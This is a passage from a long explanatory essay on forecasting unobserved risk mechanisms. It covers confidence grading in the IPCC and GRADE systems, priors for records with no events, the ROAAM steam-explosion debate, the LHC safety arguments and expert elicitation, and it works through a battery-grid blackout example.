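| Adverse outcome pathway | High plausibility, low empirical support | Raters judge the two separately |
| Flage and Aven's checklist | Weak | Missing data are enough to limit the grade |
| NUSAP, if averaged | Possibly middling | Good scores offset bad ones |
| National Intelligence Estimates | Any level | Analysts weigh the grounds without a formula |

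Some scales cap the grade when there are no observations, while others let different strengths compensate for the lack of them. The IPCC lets agreement compensate. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, authors can rate their confidence even when evidence is limited, provided that the existing literature generally agrees. This is risky for an unobserved mechanism. If five research groups agree because they all use the same grid model, their agreement adds little to the evidence from one group.

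A strict cap on steps supported by "theory alone" ignores how well the theory has been tested. An engineer who finds an arithmetic error in a bridge design relies on theory, but engineers have checked the theory of bridge loads against many real structures. A loose analogy between power grids and financial markets has no such record. A good compromise is to cap the grade unless the same theory has made correct predictions about similar systems, and to treat those successes as indirect evidence.

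### Grading the battery steps

The IPCC grid is a reasonable choice for the battery company because it can accommodate records, trials and simulations. The analysts first turn each step into a claim with a number, then grade it:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. About 1% of updates carry a fault past testing | Medium: 300 real updates, but only 3 faults | High | High |
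| 2. About 20% of those faults would make all the sites switch in step | Limited: 10 bench trials with a few controllers | Medium | Low |
| 3. Grid protection would fail to contain about 4% of such switches | Limited: one simulation, unchecked against real events | Low: engineers defend anything from 1% to 50% | Very low |

The grade for step 1 applies only to faults in general, because step 2 covers whether such a fault could switch the batteries.

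Step 3 has limited evidence and low agreement. In such cases, the IPCC rules from Mastrandrea and colleagues call for reporting those two ratings without a confidence level. The company wants one entry per step, so it departs from these rules by using "very low" and keeping the ratings beside it. The engineers can see from "very low" that there is a problem, but the ratings are more useful for deciding what to do about it. Because the evidence is rated "unchecked against real events", they could run the simulation on a past disturbance in the same grid and compare the result with what happened.

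### Can the chain get a better grade than its weakest step?

Averaging the grades for each step is generally the wrong way to grade the whole chain. The chain's estimate is a product, so an error in any one step carries over to it in full. It would therefore be a mistake to call a chain "medium" because its grades run from high to very low. Analysts could also raise the average by adding an easy step, such as "the company sends an update," and grading it very high.

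The chain may even deserve a lower grade than any of its steps, because errors in the same direction compound. The steps may also fail to connect as expected. In the heart drug trial, the evidence for each step was respectable, but the drugs had an effect that the chain did not include.

One exception is that people may have direct evidence for the chain as a whole. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieves pain long before John Vane explained in 1971 how it does so, and their ignorance of the middle steps did not weaken that evidence. Nobody has watched an unobserved mechanism run from end to end, so a forecaster can rarely use this exception in full. A trial of the whole chain on a small, isolated grid would come closest to providing such evidence.

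A forecaster can also be more confident in an upper limit than in an estimate, because a chain of events cannot be more likely than any one of its steps. If the analysts are highly confident that no more than 3% of updates contain a fault that testing misses, they can be just as confident that no more than 3% of updates will cause a blackout through such a fault, however little they know about the grid. This is little help to the battery board, because even at 1% per update, the chance of at least one faulty update among the next 300 is about 95%, so the limit allows almost any probability of a blackout over the ten years.

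GRADE has a similar rule for treatments that affect several outcomes critical to a decision. The overall grade is normally the lowest grade among those outcomes. The battery company should do the same by grading its estimate for the chain "very low" and noting that step 3 is the reason.

### How consistently do raters grade?

A grade is of little use if it depends mainly on who gives it. The most direct test is to have several people grade the same evidence separately. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) did this in *The GRADE Approach Is Reproducible in Assessing the Quality of Evidence of Quantitative Evidence Syntheses*. They trained 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE, then asked each to rate the evidence for 16 medical outcomes, first by overall impression and then using the GRADE criteria.

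The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and values near 0 mean almost none. Agreement on overall impressions was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the GRADE members. Using the criteria raised it to 0.66 and 0.72, so the students did nearly as well as the people who knew the system best. But all the raters had just been trained, and the evidence came from the kind of medical reviews GRADE was designed for.

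Reviewers agree less when the evidence is messier. *Interrater Reliability of Grading Strength of Evidence Varies with the Complexity of the Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Berkman et al., 2013) tested a related American system on material from two reviews. Experienced reviewers could reach very different grades from the same evidence, particularly when they could not combine the studies statistically and had to rely on their own judgment. Evidence for an unobserved mechanism is nearly always of this kind, so the figure of about 0.7 probably overstates how well reviewers would agree on it.

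The evidence about the IPCC scales is less direct. *Uncertainty* cites a study by Janzwood, who counted the scales' terms in three special reports published in 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 12 authors from two of the reports and 2 members of the IPCC's Bureau. The study shows that authors understood the scales differently, but not how often teams would agree, because it did not ask different teams to grade the same findings.

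Most interviewees treated the grid as a conversion table, so that "limited evidence, high agreement" became "medium confidence". Two thought a confidence level added the author's personal responsibility for the judgment. Most also thought likelihood terms described the results of particular models or statistical analyses, while confidence was a judgment about whether a finding was true, but one regarded "very confident" and "very likely" as practically equivalent. The sample was small, and only two interviewees had worked on the IPCC's reports on physical science, where likelihood terms are most common.

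Several authors blamed a lack of time for inconsistent use of the terms, and some added them only after writing most of a section. A grade chosen that late can easily become a label for a conclusion the author has already reached.

In these counts, findings with low certainty were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries for policymakers. Interviewees said this was because space was short and governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. In the summary of the 2019 report on the oceans and frozen regions, 98.5% of the terms came from the confidence scale and only 0.5% described evidence and agreement. Most readers may therefore never see an unobserved mechanism that received a low grade, or the reasons for that grade.

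Other researchers think the IPCC grades too cautiously. According to *Study shows IPCC is underselling climate change* (2019), Salvador Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found that intermediate terms for certainty were the most common in the IPCC's fifth assessment, and that the highest levels of certainty applied to barely 8% of the findings they examined. They concluded that the reports understate what scientists know. The count alone does not show that the grades were too low, since many findings about the climate may really be of middling certainty. Someone would have to regrade the evidence or check how often the findings held up.

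More explicit rules might make the grades more consistent. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues argue that authors often base confidence statements on expert judgment without a repeatable process. For studies of how well climate policies have worked, they propose starting from systematic reviews, which search for and assess all the relevant studies by a stated method. This would be harder for unobserved mechanisms, which have few studies to review, but forecasters could still write down their grading rules before they look at the evidence.

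### Are the IPCC's terms well defined?

Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn criticized the foundations of the IPCC's system in 2015. According to *Uncertainty*, they argued that the reports leave the concepts and theory behind "risk" and "uncertainty" unclear. One problem is the rule against interpreting confidence as a probability. On one common view, a probability is a person's degree of belief in a statement, so an author who is "highly confident" that a finding is true would seem to be giving it a high probability. The IPCC has not explained clearly what else the phrase could mean.

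The likelihood scale has a similar problem. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the IPCC's likelihoods are neither always frequencies, as in classical statistics, nor always degrees of belief. "Very likely" may mean different things in different chapters, even though both define it as 90 to 100%.

The IPCC has answered part of the criticism. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, points to guidance for the sixth assessment that defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences and does not require authors to quantify it. The guidance settles what the IPCC means by "risk" but not by "confidence".

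The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill propose a better approach, which is to assign confidence to a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. The narrower the range, the more precise the claim and the less confidence it deserves. The battery engineers could at the same time have low confidence that the chance in step 3 is between 3% and 6%, medium confidence that it is between 1% and 50%, and high confidence that it is between 0.1% and 80%.

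Zanetti applies the same idea to earthquakes and other natural hazards. Analysts usually ask experts how likely each model is to be correct and turn the answers into precise weights. Zanetti objects that experts often give only qualitative judgments, so the choice of weights is partly arbitrary and can make the hazard look too large or too small. Ranking ranges by confidence avoids inventing those weights. It also lets the required confidence depend on the stakes, so the battery board could require more confidence before closing a site than before ordering another test.

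This approach gives "confidence" a clear meaning without turning it into another probability. The engineers still have to choose the ranges, though, and could disagree about whether 1% to 50% deserves medium or low confidence. They also need a written account of the evidence.

Katharine Mach and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, have proposed simplifying the system by dropping the confidence scale and describing scientific understanding on a single five-level scale. But nearly all of Janzwood's interviewees thought the existing system worked reasonably well, although they wanted clearer instructions. Authors can find a scale workable without agreeing on what it means, so their approval does not answer Aven and Renn's criticism.

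Precise definitions also matter because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. *Uncertainty* recounts that Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to the word "dominant" at the meeting that approved the 2021 report on physical science, because it was not one of the IPCC's defined terms. The chapter argues that they used such objections to slow the meeting and cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. Clearer definitions might settle some of these disputes, but they would give delegates more grounds to object to ordinary words.

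The IPCC used the 2010 guidance for its fifth and sixth assessments and seems to be using it again for the seventh. A February 2026 IPCC workshop paper still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. It describes GRADE as complementary to that note and suggests more detailed instructions for particular kinds of evidence. The IPCC has not endorsed the paper. In March 2026, governments postponed a review of the IPCC's wider principles and procedures, the IPCC announced after its Bangkok meeting.

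IPCC authors have started writing, and experts could review the first draft on physical science from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). Governments have yet to agree when the reports should appear. UA.News' *Науковці IPCC продовжать роботу над звітами попри глухий кут* reported that they suspended a meeting in Addis Ababa in October without setting dates. ABC Color's *La COP31 blinda el trabajo del IPCC* (2026) described a draft decision from the COP31 climate summit in November that called for more clarity about the work programme. Any new guidance on confidence would now reach at least some authors after they had graded their first findings.

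## Estimating a probability from theory and from a record with no events

The battery company has graded the evidence for its chain "very low", but the board still needs a number. The analysts can work from the engineers' theory, which is already split into steps, and from a record of 300 updates without a blackout. They can conclude very little from the record, though it looks firmer than the theory because it consists of real updates.

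### What 300 quiet updates rule out

Statisticians often start with the "rule of three". If each update causes a blackout with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 quiet updates in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives a p of about 1%, and for any large number n of trials without an event, the limit is about 3/n. Rates above 1% would produce so quiet a record less than one time in 20, so the analysts can rule them out at the usual 95% level. (This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. To say that, the analysts would need a view about the rate from before they saw the record.)

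If the true rate were at the 1% limit, the chance of at least one blackout in the next 300 updates would be 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. To show from the record alone that the rate is below the board's cut-off of about one in 300,000, the analysts would need about 900,000 updates without a blackout, which would take the company 30,000 years at 30 updates a year.

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke up in January 1986. NASA's managers had put the chance of such a loss at about one in 100,000 per flight, but 24 safe flights could rule out only rates above about 12%. By the end of the programme, 2 of 135 flights (about 1.5%) had ended in disaster.

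### The prior decides the answer

The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the rate. To estimate the rate itself from a record with no events, analysts have to state how plausible they found each possible rate before they saw the record. Statisticians call this assumption a prior.

Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. With this uniform prior, the chance that the next update is quiet after k quiet ones is (k + 1)/(k + 2). For 300 more quiet updates, the analysts multiply:

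301/302 × 302/303 × ... × 600/601 = 301/601

Almost everything cancels. The chance of staying quiet is about 50%, so the chance of a blackout is also about 50%.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, chosen so that the result does not depend on how the analyst expresses the rate. With this prior, the chance of another quiet update after k quiet ones is (k + 0.5)/(k + 1). Multiplying the terms for the next 300 updates gives a 71% chance that all of them are quiet, and so a 29% chance of at least one blackout.

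Both priors assign zero probability to the mechanism being impossible. Suppose the analysts instead give even odds that it is impossible, and otherwise treat all rates as equally plausible. An impossible mechanism makes 300 quiet updates certain, while the probability of that record if the mechanism is possible is 1/301, by Laplace's multiplication started from the first update. The record therefore shifts the odds from even to 301 to 1 against the mechanism being possible, which is a probability of 1/302, or 0.33%. If the mechanism is possible, a blackout in the next 300 updates has a 50% chance, so the overall probability of a blackout in that period is 0.17%.

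| Prior | Chance of a blackout in the next 300 updates |
|---|---|
| All rates equally plausible (Laplace) | 50% |
| More weight near 0 and 100% (Jeffreys) | 29% |
| Even odds that it is impossible, otherwise all rates equally plausible | 0.17% |
| Even odds that it is impossible, otherwise one blackout in 10,000 updates | 1.5% |

The expected loss from the same 300 updates ranges from about 170,000 to 50 million euros. Laplace's prior is absurd here because it implies that, before the first update, the company saw an even chance of blacking out the region. The 0.17% estimate rests less obviously on the same absurd assumption, that a possible mechanism would probably have caused a blackout within a few updates, so the lack of one counts heavily against the mechanism being possible. In the last row of the table, the analysts keep the even odds but assume that a possible mechanism would rarely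 cause a blackout, and the estimate is about nine times higher.

With no events to count, the analysts' only basis for a prior is the engineers' theory. The figures for the three steps (3 in 300, 2 in 10 and 40 in 1,000) multiply to 8 in 100,000 per update, or 2.4% over ten years. This estimate keeps all the weaknesses of those steps. If step 3 could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the ten-year probability could be anywhere from 0.6% to 26%. But the analysts can explain where the 2.4% came from, which they can't do for the 50%.

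### When silence is evidence

People often repeat that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Sometimes it is. The test is to compare the chance of seeing nothing if the mechanism is real with the chance of seeing nothing if it is not:

odds after the record = odds before × P(nothing seen, given real) / P(nothing seen, given not real)

If the faulty update is not a real danger, a record with no blackouts is certain, so the denominator is 1. The numerator depends on how often a real mechanism would cause a blackout. If it caused one per 100 updates, the chance of 300 updates without a blackout would be only 5%, and the record would be strong evidence against such a mechanism. At one per 1,000, the chance is 74%. At the engineers' 8 in 100,000, it is 98%, and someone who gave the mechanism a 50% chance of being real should barely lower that estimate.

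The comparison works only if the mechanism had a fair chance to operate during the period on record. Suppose the company had too few batteries to disturb the grid until its last 60 updates. The first 240 then provide no evidence about the risk of a blackout, and the rule of three allows a rate of up to 5% per update instead of 1%. People must also have been able to detect the effect. They would notice a regional blackout, but batteries that wore out slightly faster after each update could go undetected for years.

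Near misses can add information when the harm has never happened. If an update had once switched 40 of the company's 400 sites, that would be better evidence about step 2 than ten bench trials. Near misses are hard to interpret, though, because the forecaster has to decide which step each one tests. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had found hot gas eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. On one flight it had burned a third of the way through a seal, and some at NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong. The damaged seals were evidence that the first steps of a failure were happening, but only weak evidence that the last step would not happen.

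Reported near misses may also rise only because staff have started reporting them. The battery company should count near misses using a fixed definition, such as "any update that switched more than one site without an instruction to do so".

### Disasters that leave no one to record them

A different problem arises when the worst event, such as an asteroid impact that wiped out humanity, would have killed everyone who could have recorded it. Survivors will always find a record without such an event, however dangerous their world has been. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the record the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate such risks.

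Teruji Thomas rejects this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that we could not have found such a catastrophe in our past, but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record in the way survivorship bias does. Suppose the chance of extinction is either 50% or 0.1% per century, and humanity has survived ten centuries. The probability of surviving that long is about 1 in 1,000 at the higher risk and about 99 in 100 at the lower. Anyone who counts their own survival as evidence should therefore strongly favour the lower risk. The anthropic shadow arises only if one takes survival as given and does not count it as evidence.

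Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence counts as ordinary evidence. Forecasters can sensibly avoid relying on either answer by looking for records that would exist whether or not we did, such as craters on the Moon.

The battery board does not face this problem, because the staff would survive a blackout. It could still face ordinary survivorship bias, which Thomas does not dispute. If the analysts surveyed other battery operators and found no blackouts, they would have to check whether any operator had caused one, gone bankrupt, and so been missing from the survey.

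### How often do proposed mechanisms turn out to be right?

Even without a record for this mechanism, forecasters could ask how often similar mechanisms have turned out to be real. Drug development offers an unusually good record of this. Nearly every new drug that enters human trials comes with a theory, for instance that blocking a certain protein will slow a certain disease, and laboratory results to support it.

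Most drug candidates that enter human trials fail. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) estimated that 13.8% of these development programmes end in approval, while a 2021 report from the American industry association BIO put the figure at 7.9% for the preceding decade. Educated people had invested large sums in the theory behind each drug, so a plausible mechanism with laboratory support is not enough to make approval likely.

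Better evidence for an early link in a causal chain can predict whether the whole chain works, which gives some support to grading evidence step by step. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) compared drug programmes whose target had a genetic link to the disease with programmes whose target did not. Those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed, so if 9% of unsupported programmes succeed, about 23% of supported ones do. The advantage grew with confidence that researchers had identified the right gene, but hardly depended on the size of the gene's effect.

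Drug success rates are a poor guide to the probability of a risk mechanism. A drug can fail because it is toxic, its effect is too small or the company runs out of money, even if the underlying theory is correct. Approval also requires a benefit large enough to satisfy a regulator, and a mechanism can cause harm without meeting any such threshold. Companies select which candidates to test, whereas a hazard list may include any concern someone raised. Finally, a 10% success rate for theories is not the probability of a blackout within ten years, since a real mechanism may still be rare.

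The drug record gives the battery company a reason to doubt a chain that looks convincing on paper, but it doesn't supply a number for the forecast. Multiplying the analysts' 2.4% by a base rate of 10% would probably count the same doubts twice, because the three steps already allow for the ways the theory could fail. The company's own files would offer a closer comparison. If engineers had listed 80 untested hazards over the years, and later tests had confirmed 6, the analysts could use that rate to check whether their estimates for new hazards were generally too high.

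### Putting numbers on physical judgment

Nuclear engineers have had to estimate the chance of accidents that nobody has seen or can test at full scale. Theo Theofanous, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, developed the Risk Oriented Accident Analysis Methodology (ROAAM) to do this. *A Framework for Assessment of Severe Accident Management Effectiveness* (Kudinov, Galushin and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works.

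The analyst first separates the parts of the accident that physics can describe, called causal relations, from the parts it cannot yet pin down, called intangibles. Calculations cover the causal relations. For the intangibles, the analyst chooses a level on a scale:

| Probability | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | "within known trends but obtainable only at the edge-of-spectrum parameters" |
| 1/100 | "cannot be positively excluded, but it is outside the spectrum of reason" |
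| 1/1000 | "physically unreasonable and violates well-known reality" |

At the last level, the analyst can also give positive reasons why the behaviour will not occur. The scale is meant to stay consistent when probabilities are multiplied. If an accident requires one event from the edge of the spectrum and another, independent event from outside the spectrum of reason, its probability is 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1000, and it counts as physically unreasonable.

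Kudinov and colleagues call the scale arbitrary, and Theofanous did not intend the numbers to be final. The analyst uses them to carry the judgments through the calculation, then translates the result back into words. The aim is to show that a hazard is too unlikely to matter rather than to find its exact probability. Outside experts review the reasoning instead of supplying the numbers. ROAAM also keeps uncertainty about the physics separate from the frequency of the equipment failures that start an accident, so that a low failure frequency cannot offset uncertainty about the physics.

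In the battery case, the engineers might use the scale for step 3. If they decide that grid protection would fail only under conditions at the edge of what the grid experiences, step 3 gets 1/10 and the ten-year chance of a blackout is 5.8%. If they decide that failure is outside the spectrum of reason, step 3 gets 1/100 and the chance is 0.6%. The scale has no level in between, so choosing one phrase over the other changes the forecast about tenfold. But the engineers can use evidence to argue for one phrase or the other. For example, they could ask the grid operator whether conditions that bad have ever occurred.

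### Steam explosions in reactors

The most public test of the method was on a mechanism called alpha-mode failure. In a severe accident, a reactor's core could melt and pour into the water at the bottom of the steel vessel around it. The water could flash to steam and explode, throwing material upwards hard enough to tear off the top of the vessel and send it through the concrete containment building. Radioactive material would then escape early, before people nearby could leave.

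Early estimates varied widely. The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance of this failure, given a core melt, between one in 10 and one in 10,000, with a median of one in 100, according to an NRC staff paper. A later study at Sandia National Laboratories used different sets of assumptions and got probabilities as high as 1. Its middle result was one in 10,000, but the study warned against treating that as a best estimate.

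The NRC convened a Steam Explosion Review Group, which held a workshop in November 1984. Mayinger's paper for the workshop, *Steam Explosions and Their Relevance for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1984), reported agreement that the original estimates of the risk were several orders of magnitude too high, although this conclusion still rested on hypothetical assumptions. In its 1985 report, *A Review of the Current Understanding of the Potential for Containment Failure*, the group reached a consensus that an explosion strong enough to breach the containment had a low probability. The members disagreed with Sandia's method of estimating the uncertainty but wanted research to continue.

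Theofanous, Najafi and Rumble (1987) then applied the new framework in *An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure. Part I*. They considered in turn the size of the hole through which the core would pour, the amount of fuel that would mix with water, the energy of the explosion, the energy left in the missile and the damage to the building. They concluded that steam explosions did not pose a significant threat to containment. The calculation covered one type of reactor, at low pressure, and left out repeated explosions.

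Several specialists objected in print, and Marshall Berman of Sandia wrote the longest critique, *Comments on "An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure. Parts I-IV"* (1988). He pointed out that the failure has a threshold. By his reading of the study's own curve, a missile with 7% more energy would breach the building about a million times more often, and one with 46% more energy would certainly breach it. A small error in an early step could therefore overturn the conclusion. The NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk* says more generally that thresholds can dominate the high end of a range of risk estimates while hardly affecting the low end.

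Berman thought such an error likely, because no experiment had validated the model of how fuel and water mix. Using assumptions he considered at least as reasonable, he calculated about five to eight times as much fuel in the mixture. He also objected that calling a probability of 1/1000 "physically unreasonable" expressed the authors' opinion and had no connection with what was physically unreasonable, and that restricting judgments to powers of ten could make their products too small. Finally, he complained that review panels had already cited the study as a reason to cut the research that could have tested it.

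Michael Corradini, the review group's vice-chairman, was more sympathetic but made a similar criticism. In a letter of March 1988, he called the result a "quantitative opinion" that he expected readers to mistake for a technical fact. He added that if people knew the starting conditions and understood the explosion, the probability would be close to 0 or 1, so any value in between described their ignorance. He also admitted that no one in his group had been able to assess the structural analysis critically. That mattered because the study assumed that a strong explosion would break the bottom of the vessel first and lose much of its energy there, and without this assumption the estimated failure probability rose a hundredfold.

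Theofanous conceded little to Berman in his published response (1988). He wrote that a pure scientist "can play agnostic forever" but an engineer has to know when the basis for a decision is adequate, since delay has risks of its own. He reported that a new model, which treated fuel, water and steam separately, predicted similar or smaller amounts of mixing. Because the same team built both models, this comparison could reveal some errors of simplification but not a misunderstanding of the physics that affected both. In his reply to Corradini, he did not object to putting more emphasis on subjectivity. He expected the remaining uncertainty to shrink as more independent researchers contributed.

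The NRC polled eleven experts for a second review of alpha-mode containment failure in the mid-1990s, and all but two considered the issue resolved from a risk perspective, according to *A reassessment of the potential for an alpha-mode containment failure*. They meant that the probability of such a failure was very low, that it contributed little or nothing to a nuclear plant's overall risk, and that more research was unlikely to change the probability appreciably.

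This outcome supports Theofanous's conclusion more than his scale. Experts had a decade of additional research to draw on, and nobody had asked them whether "outside the spectrum of reason" really corresponds to one in 100. No count of real accidents could have settled that either. In the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, about 20 tonnes of molten core flowed into the water at the bottom of the vessel without destroying it, but one such case is little evidence about a one-in-100 event. The more useful lesson is that stating each judgment in the chain let critics test specific parts, such as the mixing model and the treatment of the bottom of the vessel, which they could not have done with a bare "one in 10,000".

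ROAAM is hard to apply when the steps interact strongly. Kudinov and colleagues explain that in Nordic boiling water reactors, operators can try to cool the melting core inside the vessel. Success ends the danger, but if the attempt fails, the delay can produce a larger and hotter pool of melt, and a worse explosion when it escapes. A cautious analyst therefore does not know whether to assume more cooling or less.

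Galushin, Grishchenko and Kudinov (2018), in *Risk Analysis Framework for Decision Support for Severe Accident Mitigation Strategy*, deal with intangibles by trying many probability distributions for them and recording the failure probability each produces. In a total power loss with the original containment door, the chance of an unacceptable release exceeded 1/10 in every run. With a reinforced door, it exceeded 1/10 in only 3.7% of runs. They describe the figures as indicative, but the comparison supports strengthening the door even though the true probability is unknown.

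### The chance that the argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg express their doubt about very small estimates as a formula. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X given A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is 10^-9, and a reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in 1,000 of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10^-6 to the probability of disaster, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from that possibility.

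If the report had said 10%, the same doubts would have changed the total only slightly, and they could as easily have lowered it.

Ord and colleagues collect evidence on how often arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1 to 2% of cases, even though patients' lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

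None of these figures is the rate used in the formula. Many rounding errors change nothing important, and a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. Medical papers may also have different error rates from physics papers. Together, though, the figures make it hard to defend a P(not A) of one in a million for a complicated argument that few people have checked.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. An error of theory led Lord Kelvin to estimate the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one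 program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A forecaster can look for each kind of error separately, since repeating a calculation can catch a unit error but not a reaction missing from the model.

### The collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN began smashing protons together at very high energies, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists never published odds for this, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. With a probability that small, the first half of the formula is practically zero, and the answer depends entirely on the chance of a flaw and on how likely the disaster would be if there were one.

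Physicists had considered whether collisions at an earlier, smaller collider at Brookhaven might produce "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more strange matter. They argued that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars, and concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk.

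Five years after the Brookhaven collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival could not by itself prove the collider safe, since observers exist only on planets that survive. They used the Earth's age instead. If planets were often destroyed, most observers should live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They calculated from this that the risk was below 10^-12 per year. Ord and colleagues think the episode exposed a flaw in an important safety argument. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the flaw was smaller than they think, though the experts had still failed to consider the question.

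In the main safety analysis for the LHC, Steven Giddings and Mangano made a series of arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. According to several theories, any black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep its electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would long since have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all of these arguments to fail. Combining arguments in this way is the best way to reduce P(not A), provided that they do not share a hidden assumption.

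Ord and colleagues still did not consider the question settled. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires the probability of a flaw, P(not A), multiplied by the probability of disaster given a flaw, P(X given not A), to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were as low as one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume that without further argument.

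That last number is the weakest part of their case. A flaw in a proof of safety does not make the danger real. If the LHC analysis failed, a physicist would fall back on what was known before it, including that a disaster needs several unconfirmed ideas about gravity to be true at once. She could reasonably give an estimate well below 0.15%, but she would have to justify it, and Ord and colleagues are right that a figure of 10^-40 hides the need to do so. The LHC has since run for more than a decade without a disaster, but this adds almost no evidence, because ten safe years alone would rule out only annual risks above about 25%.

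The formula is useful only for harms for which someone has described a mechanism. Without that limit, it might seem to forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to that outcome, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out. Their reasoning is close to Hansson's test of alternative effects.

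The battery analysts could use the formula when someone argues for dropping the faulty update from the forecast. Suppose a consultant argues that an existing safety device reduces the chance of a blackout to one in a million over ten years. If the argument is flawed, the analysts' estimate is still 2.4%. With a 2% chance of a flaw, the total probability is about 0.05%, nearly 500 times the consultant's figure but still below the 0.1 percentage points that would matter to the board. With a 5% chance of a flaw, it is 0.12%, and the mechanism stays in the forecast. The analysts would learn more by checking how often the consultant's past arguments had proved sound than by asking the consultant to refine the one-in-a-million figure.

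## Asking experts for the missing probabilities

The weakest number in the battery forecast is the one for step 3, the chance that grid protection fails to contain a sudden switch of every site. The company could ask people who know grid protection better than its own engineers do. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from specialists. The organisers decide in advance what to ask, in what order, and how to combine the answers, and they record the experts' reasons. An elicitation adds no observations, because it only collects judgments about existing evidence.

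### How an elicitation works

The organisers first need a question that can be read only one way. "Could grid protection fail?" is too vague. They might instead ask: "Suppose all 400 sites go from charging to discharging within one second, at an hour when the company normally sends updates. In how many of 1,000 such cases would at least a million people lose power?" *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing each question as an experiment that is possible in principle, though not in practice.

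The organisers then choose the experts and send them all the same evidence, such as the simulation, its assumptions and the records of past disturbances. Each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. The best guess comes last because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it, which makes their ranges too narrow. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them. They may find that one person was thinking of a summer afternoon and another of a spring night. Finally, they answer again and the organisers combine the results.

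A full elicitation takes a lot of time and money. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* therefore allows lighter versions, but even these must include a well-defined question, suitable experts, a review of the evidence, precautions against psychological bias and a record of the reasoning.

Three widely used protocols differ mainly in how the experts communicate and who produces the final number:

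- **Delphi:** The experts never meet. A facilitator collects anonymous answers, circulates a summary with the reasons, and repeats this for two or more rounds. Anonymity stops a senior figure from dominating, but misunderstandings are harder to clear up.
- **SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework):** The experts judge privately, then meet and agree on the probabilities that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. Nobody has to adopt these as a personal view.
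- **IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate):** The experts answer privately, discuss the anonymised answers, and answer privately again. The facilitator combines the second answers with a formula, so the experts do not have to agree.

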